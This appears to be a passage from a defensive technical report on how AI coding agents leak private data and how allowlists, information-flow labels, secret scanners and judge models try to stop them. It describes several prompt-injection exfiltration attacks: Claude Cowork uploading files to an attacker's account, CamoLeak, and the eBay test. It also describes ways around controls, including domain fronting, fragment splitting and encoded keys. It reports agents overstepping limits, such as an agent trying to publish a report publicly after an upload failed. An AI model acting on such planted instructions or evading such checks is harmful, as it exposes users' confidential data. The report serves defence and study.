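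| OpenAI Codex | Off; the cloud version has access during setup only | Cloud version: common dependencies | Optional limit to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | No, though some calls need approval |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Open until the user turns the sandbox on; then each new domain needs approval | None | Only through a custom proxy | No |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Limited by a firewall | Package and container registries, certificate authorities and similar | None listed | No |
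| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Limited by a firewall | Basic infrastructure, with optional bundles for each programming language | None listed | Yes |

Codex has the strictest defaults, but users can easily loosen them too far. The local version has one setting for network access and another for the proxy that restricts it. A user who turns on only the first gives the agent's commands unrestricted access. In the cloud version, setup scripts have full internet access and can use the environment's secrets, which OpenAI removes before the agent starts. If the user gives the agent internet access, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a list of about 70 domains for common dependencies, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com.

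Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it is enabled but can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox. The agent can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually with the user's approval. Administrators can block both behaviors in the settings.

On macOS, `gh` may fail inside the sandbox because it can't verify encrypted connections there. Anthropic suggests excluding `gh` from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access and stored login. The network limits also no longer apply to `gh`, which can create public repositories and gists.

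GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly the Copilot coding agent, has a firewall that is on by default. The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from its command line, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Repository administrators originally chose the firewall settings, and by default they still do. Since April 2026, however, an organisation has been able to fix the settings for all its repositories and stop them from adding domains, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

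When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning helps a developer notice an attack or a domain missing from the allowlist. If the command contains private data and the pull request is public, the warning could also expose the data that the firewall blocked.

Agentic Workflows has the broadest coverage of the four. Its gateway starts each MCP server in a separate container, and the same proxy can apply a domain list to each one. This keeps a tool server from contacting domains that aren't on its list, but it doesn't limit what the server can do on its own service. GitHub's MCP server, for example, has to reach GitHub to work, and a call that reads an issue goes to the same network destination as one that posts a comment. The choice of tools and the token still determine which of those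 actions the server can take.

The lists also treat subdomains differently. In Codex, an entry for `example.com` permits only that host. In both GitHub products, it also permits every subdomain, so a team that copies its Codex list to GitHub may allow more hosts than it intended. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, the list in Agentic Workflows also determines which links the agent may include in its posts. If Acme adds a domain so that builds can download a library, links to that domain will also be allowed in the agent's public comments.

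### Web-fetch tools

Many agents have a built-in tool for reading web pages, separate from the command line. Four of the eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied had one. Although such a tool only reads pages, the address it requests can carry data out. One of the four agents could fetch pages and read files outside the project without asking the user, so planted text could make it send out files from anywhere on the developer's computer.

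Extensions also weakened approval. One agent's built-in fetch tool always required approval, but extensions set the approval rules for their own tools. Seven of the ten most-installed extensions that gave the agent tools skipped approval, including a web search extension from Microsoft.

The researchers extracted files from four agents without any approval, by more than one route. According to their list of disclosures, they had reported the fetch tool's missing approval to the vendor, which had not yet fixed it. Some vendors dismissed other findings as intended behaviour, largely because the user starts the process by asking the agent to read something.

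Since the agents are anonymous, outsiders can't check whether that vendor has changed its default. Controls on shell commands have improved. Lee and colleagues criticised one agent for blocking all network access, which also stopped legitimate work. They suggested a list of permitted addresses instead, and Codex and Claude Code now both offer such a list.

Network restrictions don't always cover an agent's fetch tool. Claude Code's list of allowed domains limits shell commands but not its fetch tool, which has separate permission rules. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, web search and web fetch bypass the network controls entirely, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Codex's search tool reads by default from an index that OpenAI maintains, so a search doesn't send a request that an attacker's server could record. GitHub's workflow firewall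 sends the fetch tool's requests through the same proxy as everything else.

### A domain is not a sink

An allowlist works best against servers that the agent has no reason to contact. It would have stopped OpenAI's agents from putting ChatGPT users' images on outside hosting sites, but not the PixelLeak agents, which posted on GitHub, a service that almost any coding agent needs.

An agent at Acme can use one permitted domain to reach a billing thread that only staff can read, the public issues in `acme/app`, a new public gist, and an attacker's repository. The proxy receives the same domain name for all four. Docker, whose sandbox for agents filters by domain, warns that agents could exfiltrate data through user-generated content on github.com, and Anthropic gives a similar warning. The ready-made lists permit package registries so that builds can download libraries, but these registries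 also accept uploads from people with accounts.

In January 2026, Claude Cowork had this weakness. It ran code in a virtual machine that could reach very few domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude. Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In the demonstration, the user gave the agent a folder of confidential property files and a document containing planted instructions. The agent then uploaded a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. Because the API was on the list of allowed destinations, the upload went through without anyone having to approve it.

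PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, a small model, but in a second test the larger Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already found this route in Claude's ability to run code, and SecurityWeek covered Rehberger's report. PromptArmor writes that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing the problem. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic has since added a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own credential, so an upload to someone else's account fails.

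The same weakness can appear in a reader's browser, as it did with CamoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Copilot Chat. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that Copilot Chat worked with its user's permissions, so text hidden in a pull request could steer it into that user's private repositories. GitHub blocks images from outside domains on its pages, which should have prevented a leak through an image's address, but the attack relied on GitHub's own image service.

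GitHub runs a proxy on one of its own domains that fetches outside images for its readers. It signs each proxied address so that people can't make up new ones. Legit Security's researcher prepared signed addresses in advance, and requests for those images carried private text out a little at a time. The test leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project, and a search for cloud keys also worked. GitHub fixed the problem by 14 August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat. A firewall around the agent would not have prevented the leak, because the user's browser requested the images.

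One of the agents in *Takedown* had a similar flaw in its diagram viewer, which loaded pictures from any server without asking. The agent's own program made the request, so a firewall around the whole program could have blocked it, but a firewall around only shell commands could not have.

Programs can also get around an allowlist of domain names through domain fronting. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox relies on the name a program gives when it connects. Because many websites share the same delivery network, a program can sometimes give the name of a permitted site, then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. Docker describes this technique as inherent to HTTPS proxying.

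### Narrower rules and what they cost

A team can limit a permitted domain by path, HTTP method or credential. Each limit identifies a sink more precisely than the domain alone does. Most require the proxy to decrypt the agent's traffic, because HTTPS encrypts everything except the server's name.

**Paths.** Copilot's firewall can allow an address such as `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` and block the rest of that site. GitHub's workflow firewall can do the same for chosen addresses once the team turns on decryption. On GitHub's API, a rule that permits only paths under `/repos/acme/app/` would stop the agent from creating gists and new repositories, because those requests use other paths. This rule would have prevented the PixelLeak workaround, provided the agent had no other way to reach GitHub.

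Path rules are hard to write well. One of GitHub's examples permits `https://api.github.com/repos/*/issues`. GitHub's *SSL Bump*, a guide to the decryption feature, defines the asterisk as matching text within one segment of a path. A repository takes up two segments, its owner and its name, so under that definition the example would match no repository's issues. If the asterisk can cover both segments, the example permits access to the issues of every repository on GitHub, including an attacker's. A team should test the rule with one address it should allow and one it should block.

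Some services don't put the destination in the path. GitHub's GraphQL interface, which `gh` uses for many tasks, uses the same address for every repository, and the repository is named inside the request. A path rule must either block that address, which breaks much of `gh`, or allow it for every repository.

Codex can block every HTTP request except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The agent then can't post a comment or upload a file from its command line, even to a permitted domain. It can still put data in the address of a GET request, so the limit protects data only if the domain list also excludes servers whose logs an attacker can read. Git sends a POST request when it downloads a repository over HTTPS, so an agent under this limit can't clone one that way. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that in the local version, the limit also disables SOCKS5, a more general type of proxy connection,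 because the proxy can't check whether encrypted traffic only reads data.

**Credentials.** Claude Code's sandbox has an option called masking, which shows the agent's commands only a placeholder for a token. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token when a request goes to an approved host. A misled agent can't reveal the token but can still use it, and the same is true of the AI model's key that a proxy holds in GitHub's workflows. Masking also doesn't stop an agent from using a key that an attacker supplies. Anthropic's stricter proxy for Cowork addresses that problem by tying the permitted domain to one account.

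Masking fails in less obvious ways too. If the user doesn't list approved hosts for a token, the proxy sends it to every allowed domain. If a pattern for finding the secret in a file matches nothing, the default is only to warn, and commands can still read the real file.

Decryption has its own risks. To read encrypted traffic between the agent and an outside server, GitHub's firewall creates a certificate for each session and makes the agent's container trust it. Anyone who obtained the private key could impersonate any HTTPS site to that container for up to a day. Programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working. GitHub advises against using the feature for "running untrusted code or AI agents", which is odd because it built the firewall to contain agents. *Network Permissions* presents the same feature as a way to filter an agent's traffic by path and doesn't repeat the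 warning. The design document is more consistent with the warning, explaining that GitHub chose a proxy that doesn't decrypt because decryption would break some programs and end the direct encryption between the agent and the server.

Even plain domain lists need upkeep. OpenAI says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker and most database programs don't work, and Git over SSH also fails on macOS. These failures give developers a reason to exempt the command or turn the sandbox off. Anthropic recommends allowing one more host or directory instead when that would fix the problem, because an exempt command has no network limits.

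A team that uses safe outputs can avoid much of this. Its agent reads GitHub through the gateway and leaves posting to the write job, so the agent's container may not need to reach GitHub's website or API. GitHub offers its domains as a separate bundle, which Acme could leave off the triage agent's domain list. The agent then couldn't upload anything to a gist or an attacker's repository from its command line, and Acme wouldn't have to decrypt any traffic. A developer's agent that pushes code from a laptop can't do without GitHub access as easily, so its token has to provide the limits that the domain list can't.

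The firewall's domain list doesn't apply to the write job, which runs outside the agent's container, so a comment that names a debtor could still reach the public.

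## Tracking where the data came from

Information-flow control records where data came from, for example that a name in a comment came from a private billing thread. Neither GitHub's write job nor the agent's firewall keeps this record. A program outside the agent labels data as the agent reads it, then checks the labels against the destination before the agent writes. The check relies on the labels, not the comment's wording, so clever phrasing can't bypass it.

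### From military computers to agents

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share one computer. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote a mathematical model for doing this safely. One rule stops users from reading documents above their clearance. Another stops a program that has access to secret documents from writing to a less secret file. Without the second rule, if an honest officer with clearance ran a program that somebody had tampered with, the program could copy secrets into a file anyone could open. An agent that has read an attacker's issue is in much the same position as that tampered program.

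Dorothy Denning made the idea more general in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, a result computed from two inputs is at least as restricted as each of them, even if the program never copies either one. For example, a program that prints "yes" only when a secret number is zero reveals something about the number without copying it. These dependencies are hard to trace in detail in a language model, because any word it produces may depend on any part of its prompt. The cautious assumption is therefore that an agent's output carries the labels of everything the agent has read.

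Bell and LaPadula's rules protect secrets. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed them to protect integrity, so that unreliable data couldn't contaminate data that people depend on. Twenty years later Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed decentralised information-flow control, in which data owners set the labels on their own data and decide on exceptions. GitHub uses this approach in Agentic Workflows, according to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* from GitHub Next, its research group.

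### The read and write rules

A secrecy label is a set of tags recording which restricted sources a piece of data came from, such as `private:acme/billing`. An integrity label is a set of tags recording how far its source is trusted. Agents and sinks have both kinds of label too. Writing S for a secrecy label and I for an integrity label, the rules are:

| | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may read a source if | S(source) ⊆ S(agent) | I(source) ⊇ I(agent) |
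| The agent may write to a sink if | S(sink) ⊇ S(agent) | I(sink) ⊆ I(agent) |

An agent can read data only if the agent is cleared for every restricted source the data came from and the data meets the agent's minimum trust level. It can write to a sink only if the sink is cleared for every restricted source in the agent's label and requires no more trust than the agent has.

Trust levels are ordered, so nested sets of tags can represent them. For example, merged code might have the tags {unapproved, approved, merged}, a staff member's comment {unapproved, approved}, and a stranger's comment no tags. An agent that requires at least {unapproved, approved} can read the code and the staff comment but not the stranger's.

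GitHub divides the work between two kinds of program. A guard is written for one service and labels that service's data. The guard for GitHub, for example, can distinguish a collaborator's comment from a newcomer's. A reference monitor then compares the sets of tags and allows the call, refuses it or filters the response. The monitor doesn't interpret the tags, so a team that connects Jira needs a new guard but can keep the same monitor.

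GitHub's documents seem to differ on whether an agent's own secrecy label is fixed or grows as the agent reads. According to GitHub Next, the label must already contain a source's tag before the agent can read from that source. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Configuration*, the reference for the gateway's settings, refers to the agent's "accumulated" tags, which suggests that the label grows. An agent cleared to read billing records could never post in public if its label were fixed, but if the label grew, it could post until it opened its first billing thread.

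### The rules at Acme

Suppose Acme's triage agent starts with an empty secrecy label, which grows as the agent reads. Everything in the public repository `acme/app` also has an empty secrecy label.

| What the agent does | Its secrecy label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a customer's issue in `acme/app` | {} | Allowed |
| Comments "We are looking into this" on the issue | {} | Allowed |
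| Reads a thread in `acme/billing` | {private:acme/billing} | Allowed |
| Comments "Fixed in version 4.2" on the issue | {private:acme/billing} | Refused |
| Adds a note to the thread in `acme/billing` | {private:acme/billing} | Allowed |

The monitor blocks the harmless comment about version 4.2 because the agent's label contains a tag that the public issue's label doesn't. It would block a comment disclosing a customer's debt for the same reason, even if a hijacked agent translated it into Finnish or put it in a code block.

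This is much stricter than Acme wants, and it gets stricter as the agent reads more. If the agent also reads a third repository, `acme/payroll`, its label contains two private tags. It can no longer add a note in `acme/billing`, whose readers may have no right to see payroll data, or in `acme/payroll`. It needs a sink cleared for both, and Acme may not have one. Security researchers call this label creep. A long session with many sources can leave the agent able to read but unable to post anywhere.

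The integrity rules restrict different writes. After the agent reads a stranger's issue, it has no trusted tags left, so it can't change the app's released code if Acme requires the `merged` tag there. It can still reply in a public thread, which requires no trusted tags, so an attacker could still get it to post a foolish reply.

### GitHub's integrity filter

GitHub enforced integrity before secrecy. Its filter assigns each issue, comment, pull request or commit one of five integrity levels, based mainly on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it.

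| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from users on the team's blocklist |

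A workflow sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything below it from the responses to the agent's tool calls. Since version 0.60.0, released on 17 March, the default minimum in public repositories has been "approved", according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March. In private and internal repositories, the default is "none". The public default initially did not apply to workflows that logged in through a GitHub App, but GitHub fixed this four days later, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March.

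The default suits an agent that reviews code, but not one that triages bug reports. Most customers who report a bug have never contributed code to `acme/app`, so their reports have the level "none" and Acme's agent wouldn't find them. GitHub Next suggests the minimum "unapproved" for triage, which includes regular contributors but still excludes most customers. To include customers' reports, Acme would have to set the minimum to "none", and the filter would then remove only content from people Acme has blocked.

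Maintainers can also make individual exceptions by trusting a particular user, approving an issue with a chosen GitHub label, or approving a comment with a thumbs-up if the team has enabled that option. A thumbs-down from a maintainer overrides any approval, and a block overrides everything. At Acme, a maintainer could read each new report and approve it for the agent, but would then be doing much of the triage.

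For an agent that fetches issues with its tools, a minimum of "approved" should hide most of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, because outsiders wrote them. It would let through the attacks that came from repository owners' accounts, because GitHub counts owners' content as approved. GitHub Next acknowledges the same weakness when an attacker takes over a maintainer's account.

Untrusted text can also end up approved. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so if an Acme employee pastes a stranger's email into an issue in `acme/billing`, any instructions hidden in the email become approved too. GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, so a comment that Copilot wrote after reading a stranger's text would also count as approved. Under Biba's rules, the comment could be no more trusted than the text Copilot read.

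GitHub is stricter about the notes that an agent saves for later runs. Its safe outputs specification requires a separate branch of notes for each integrity level. A run can read notes from more trusted runs but never from less trusted ones. GitHub calls a breach of this rule a Bell-LaPadula violation, but the rule comes from the Biba model. The branches don't separate notes by secrecy, so a customer's debt saved in one run could reappear in a later run without its tag, unless another part of the system restores the tag.

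### The guard on private-to-public flows

In June 2026, GitHub Next wrote that the gateway tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop it from reaching the wrong place. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's documentation from 28 April, helps to explain why. Each output server had a list of the secrecy tags it would accept, and GitHub told teams to derive that list from the repositories the agent could read. If an agent could read `acme/billing`, its output server accepted `private:acme/billing`. If the agent could read every repository its token covered, which was the default, its output server accepted every tag, so the monitor's label comparison had nothing to block.

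GitHub had designed a stricter default by 12 July. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged that day, lets workflow authors opt out of this guard. Its description refers to version 1.15.0 of the gateway specification as already defining the guard, which version 1.14.0 doesn't list among the gateway's settings. The guard may have been a response to GitLost, which Noma published on 6 July, but the dates alone don't establish that.

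The guard has two parts:

1. If the workflow runs in a public repository, the gateway lets the agent read only public repositories, whatever the workflow file permits.
2. If the sink is public, the gateway refuses every write from an agent whose secrecy label contains any tag, whatever the sink's list accepts.

According to GitHub's July *MCP Gateway* documentation, the read restriction is on by default. It would have stopped GitLost by withholding the private README, even though the token covered it. Acme's triage agent runs in `acme/app`, so it can't read `acme/billing` through the gateway, although the maintainer's token can still open that repository. This protects the invoices, but it also prevents the agent from doing the extra job for which the maintainer supplied the token.

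Workflows in private repositories are less clearly protected. According to the gateway's configuration reference, the sink's visibility is always that of the workflow's own repository, but safe outputs can write to other repositories if the team allows it. Suppose Acme runs an agent in `acme/billing` and lets it open issues in `acme/app`. The gateway would treat the sink as private and accept the billing tag, and the write job would then post the issue publicly. GitHub's safe-outputs specification suggests otherwise. An entry added on 29 September lists private data in posts to public repositories as a threat, and says that "private workflows" enforce the restrictions on public sinks by default. A team that relies on this default should test it with harmless text, or leave public repositories off the private workflow's allowlist.

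Authors can opt out by setting `private-to-public-flows` to `allow` or to a list of tool servers to exempt. Strict mode, in which GitHub's compiler rejects workflows with certain risky settings, has restricted this option more since July.

| Setting | Public workflows can read only public repositories | Public sinks refuse private tags | Strict mode in July | Strict mode since 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
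| Left out | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| List of servers | Yes | Not for the listed servers | Accepts | Refuses |
| `allow` | No | No | Refuses | Refuses |

Outside strict mode, the compiler only prints a warning. The compiler also rejects a list that names a server the workflow doesn't use, so a misspelt name causes an error instead of an unnoticed exemption. An environment variable on the gateway can also turn off the restriction on reading, so anyone auditing these workflows should check for it as well as the setting in the workflow file.

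### Planning without reading

Researchers have tried to reduce label creep by letting an agent handle data without reading it. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), stores the result of a tool call in a variable. The model that plans the work can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, so the model's labels don't change. If the model has to read the contents, it takes on the variable's labels. Before a consequential action, FIDES can check that no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and that the people who will receive the data are entitled to it. GitHub Next describes FIDES as similar to its own approach.

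CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), separates planning from reading more sharply. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values such as dates or email addresses from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the team's policies before every tool call. An instruction hidden in an issue can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the issue.

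CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack jobs for testing defences against prompt injection, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in twelve. That reduction is modest, but it doesn't predict how much Acme would lose, because the purpose of Acme's agent is to answer the public from private records, which is exactly the kind of data flow the labels block.

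Both systems still allow some attacks. Planted text can make the reading model return a false value or a misleading summary, and the program will use it if the policy permits. An attacker might get a wrong version number into a reply this way. CaMeL can also leak data through side effects, for example if the number of calls it makes depends on a secret value. This is a form of the indirect flow Denning described.

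FIDES and CaMeL can distinguish a comment that merely follows a billing search from one that uses its results. At Acme, either could let the agent send a standard acknowledgement after opening `acme/billing`, provided the planning model had not looked at the results. The monitor should still refuse to post the version number, which carries the billing tag because it comes from the private thread. Better tracking can't change that refusal, which is correct under the rule, so the agent can post the number only if Acme decides that version numbers may leave.

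### Who can make an exception

Removing a secrecy tag on purpose is called declassification. Under Myers and Liskov's model, the data's owner decides when to do it. At Acme that would be the billing team, which knows what customers expect, and not the maintainer who set up the triage workflow. GitHub's opt-out puts the decision in the workflow file and applies to a whole workflow or server. A maintainer can approve a single comment from a stranger for the agent to read, but the gateway's configuration has no way to release a single private fact.

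An overly broad label can force people to make exceptions they shouldn't need. In March, one of GitHub's own agents was assigned to audit the company's public `gh-aw` repository but couldn't download its files or read its job logs because, according to GitHub, the guard marked all such material as secret, even in public repositories. A fix on 24 March made the labels depend on the repository's visibility, but the released version of the gateway still lacked it when GitHub recorded the problem. A team in a hurry might have turned the labels off altogether.

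A small program can approve exceptions more reliably than a person if the permitted information has a simple form, because someone who approves dozens of replies a day will start to skim them. The custom write job that turns a checked fault number into a fixed sentence is a declassifier of this kind. It takes in the number with a billing tag and outputs the sentence without the tag.

Even this exception can leak a little data, though the risk is small compared with an unrestricted comment. Suppose Acme has 200 known faults, each fixed by one version. Each reply is then one of 200 possible messages, so it can carry at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, slightly less than one character of ordinary text. A hijacked agent could use its choice of fault numbers as a code. If an attacker opened 50 issues, the agent could send about 380 bits in 50 replies, enough for a short name and the amount owed.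 Acme can reduce this by limiting how many replies the workflow posts in a day and by having the program confirm that the fault matches the complaint.

According to the gateway's configuration reference, a main agent and "enclave" sessions can also share one gateway while each keeps its own labels and policies. An enclave agent at Acme could read the billing threads while the agent that answers customers kept an empty label. Any data passed between them would still need a declassifier.

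### Data that arrives without a label

The monitor compares labels, and GitHub's guard only labels data that comes through the gateway. An agent with a command line can read data in other ways. If a workflow in `acme/app` also copies `acme/billing` to the job's disk, the agent can open the files directly. This bypasses the guard, so the agent's secrecy label stays empty, and the monitor would allow a public comment that quotes the files. Passwords in environment variables have no label either.

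GitHub has closed one of these gaps with a proxy that can intercept requests from `gh` and apply the same labels that the gateway applies to tool calls. By July it recognised about 50 URL patterns and 15 kinds of GraphQL query, up from about 25 URL patterns in April. Because it checks the query as well as the URL, it can distinguish between GraphQL requests that look the same to a firewall's path rules.

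For files on disk, Acme could label the whole environment instead of each file. If the job's disk contains a copy of `acme/billing`, the agent would start with the billing tag, even if it never opens the copy. This method is crude and would block public comments from the first step, but it doesn't require watching every command. Acme could avoid the restriction by not copying the private repository to the disk.

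Developers' laptops are harder to cover. The write rule would forbid the uploads in PixelLeak, but those agents ran outside GitHub's workflows, where no gateway could apply it. A screenshot of a page running on the developer's own machine also doesn't come with a tag. To label it correctly, software on the laptop would have to record that the page came from `acme/billing`, keep that tag with the image file, and check it when the agent runs `gh`. Treating everything on a work laptop as private would avoid the tracking, but an open-source developer's agent would then need an exception to post anything in public.

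## Checking content before it is posted

A program can also check a message just before the agent posts it. This helps with unlabeled data, such as a password in an environment variable, because the check needs only the text. The simplest checks search for anything that looks like a key. More demanding ones remove particular values, use a second language model to judge the message, or hold the post until a person approves it.

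### Secret scanning

Secret scanning compares text with known credential formats. Many services issue keys that start with a fixed prefix and continue with a long random string, so a program can recognise one almost instantly without knowing what it gives access to.

In August 2025, GitHub began running this check on agents' tool calls. The MCP server that GitHub hosts scans the input of every call that involves a public repository. If it finds a secret, it blocks the call by default, explains the reason in a form the agent can use, and gives the user a link to bypass the block. The check runs before the comment is posted, so a blocked key never reaches an inbox or an archive.

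The scan would probably have caught the Anthropic key that Claude Code Security Review posted in Guan's attack, if the agent had posted it through this server. It doesn't cover posts made with `gh`. At launch it also left out private repositories, which GitHub planned to add for companies with a paid licence. In the same announcement, GitHub introduced tools for creating gists but didn't say whether the scan covers them. GitHub warns that the scan won't stop leaks of data other than secrets.

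Scanners also miss many real passwords, because people choose passwords that have no prefix. The security company Apiiro collected 1,122 public settings files that contained secrets. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of them (19%), according to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026). These tools can't distinguish a database password typed into a command from an ordinary word.

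Some scanners look for randomness instead of a format. They calculate a string's Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of character i. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, and a random key scores much higher. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that blocks values longer than 10 characters if they score above 4.

A string of n characters scores at most log₂ n, so this rule never blocks anything shorter than 17 characters, such as a random 12-character password. Lowering the limit to 3.5 would catch some of those passwords but also block most commit identifiers, the 40-character codes that developers often paste into GitHub comments.

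### Facts with no fixed pattern

A scanner that looks only at the text can't tell whether a statement is sensitive when that depends on who might read it or on the date. A customer's debt has no distinctive format, so "Lind Bakery owes €4,200" looks like thousands of harmless sentences. If Acme is announcing a new payment page in March, a comment describing it in February is a leak, but the same comment is harmless after the announcement.

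Heaton (2026) points out in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that scanners read only text, so they cannot check pictures directly. A company could first run text recognition on every image, which would find a key visible on the screen, but a billing table would become ordinary text with no pattern to match. A picture of an unannounced design might contain no revealing words, so text recognition would have missed many of the images in Glow's PixelLeak report.

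### Redacting known values

Redaction removes particular values from a message and posts the rest. The program needs a list of the values to remove, which a workflow system often has because it gave the secrets to the job. With that list, the program can catch a password that is an ordinary word, which a format scanner would miss. GitHub masks secrets in its workflow logs. The fourth of the seven stages in its write job does something similar with links.

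A check for exact matches is easy to evade, though, as in Microsoft's test with the slightly altered key. An attacker can also ask the agent to write the key backwards or in another encoding, and a program can't list every possible version.

Acme could add its customers' names to the list. The program would then remove "Lind Bakery" from a public comment but leave "the bakery that complained on Tuesday" and the amount. It would also damage harmless comments if a customer's name were an ordinary word, such as Orange. For comments that draw on billing records, refusing the whole post is safer than removing names, because the remaining text may still identify the customer.

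It is better never to put the secret in the text. KIberblick recommends that commands refer to an environment variable such as `$DB_URL`, which the computer replaces with the real value when it runs the command. The agent then handles only the variable's name, unless it prints the value.

### Leaks that don't appear in the answer

Any of these checks can fail if it runs on the wrong text. Lan and colleagues at eBay tested this with an agent that summarises web pages. They planted instructions in a page and put sensitive data, such as an API key, in the agent's prompt. When the user gave the agent a link to the page, the program automatically fetched a preview. The researchers recorded every request that reached a server standing in for the attacker's.

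The experiment tested planted text in four places (the title, description, body and links), with and without a redirect, and with the data sent whole or in four fragments. Each of the 16 combinations ran 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them, or 88%. It never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent sent the data out in a web request and gave the user a normal summary that showed no sign of the leak. A filter on the agent's final answer would have missed nearly all of these leaks. At Acme, a check on the triage agent's comments would likewise miss a key that the agent sent out in a URL. The check has to read the input of every tool call that can send data out.

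Splitting the data made it harder to spot. The first request leaked recognisable data in 97% of runs when the agent sent the data whole, but in only 26% when the agent split it. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the combinations, the agent contacted the attacker in 99% of runs with whole data and 77% with fragments. A check that examines one request at a time can miss data split into four harmless-looking fragments, so it needs to keep a record of earlier requests and examine them together.

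The figures for split data are inconsistent. The paper gives 16% for how often sensitive data appeared in any of the first three requests, but this can't be lower than the 26% for the first request alone. By the paper's definition, any fragment should count as sensitive, which would put both figures much closer to 77%. The researchers may have counted only data that a simple scan would recognise. They also don't report how often all four fragments arrived, so it isn't clear how many of these attacks gave the attacker a complete key.

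The tests of content filters are also hard to rely on. Each test used 30 attacks with the planted text in the page body. The agent tried to send data in every run without a defence, but in none with the entropy rule on. The paper suggests that the model avoids random-looking values under monitoring, but the rule acts on requests after the model has written them, and the paper describes nothing that would tell the model about the rule. An example key in the paper scores about 3.8, which is below the limit of 4, so the rule would not block it. A list of permitted domains gave a clearer result. The agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt.

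The 88% comes from one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, under conditions deliberately made easy for the attacker, so it doesn't estimate the risk for current agents. The researchers argue that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions better, but four of the five models in Nakibly and Babo's later replay ignored every attack. The finding about invisible leaks should apply better to current agents, because an agent's answer doesn't have to mention its web requests, whichever model it uses.

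The experiment measures whether agents obey an attacker. Agents can also share information that is unsuitable for their readers when no attacker is involved, as the agents in PixelLeak often did. A company can't rely on an agent to notice its own mistake, so some products have another model check what the agent is about to do.

### A second model as judge

The best-documented judge of this kind is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether an action may go ahead so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version, from March 2026. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

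The classifier doesn't check file reads, file edits inside the project, or commands that match a narrow rule the user has set. It checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision.

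The classifier judges each action against more than twenty default rules. By default, it trusts only the user's current Git repository and treats every other destination as a potential exfiltration target unless the user or company has listed it as trusted. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent prepared to post a script as a gist to share it for debugging. Under the default rules, the classifier blocks this because the user may consider the script confidential.

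In August, Anthropic added rules on which kinds of information the agent may send to which destinations. The classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push or a pull request. Under the March defaults, edits inside the project did not go through the classifier and the agent was allowed to push to its working branch, so a secret could have passed both steps and ended up in a public repository.

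At Anthropic, the new version has already stopped something very similar to PixelLeak. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do next.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a wrong decision, and removes the tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't tell where a piece of text came from. If Acme's agent proposes a comment about Lind Bakery's debt, the classifier can read the comment but not the billing thread it came from. If the agent uses a shell command to upload a screenshot, the classifier sees the file name but not the picture.

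Anthropic published these error rates for the March version:

| Test set | First look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: share of harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: share allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: share allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

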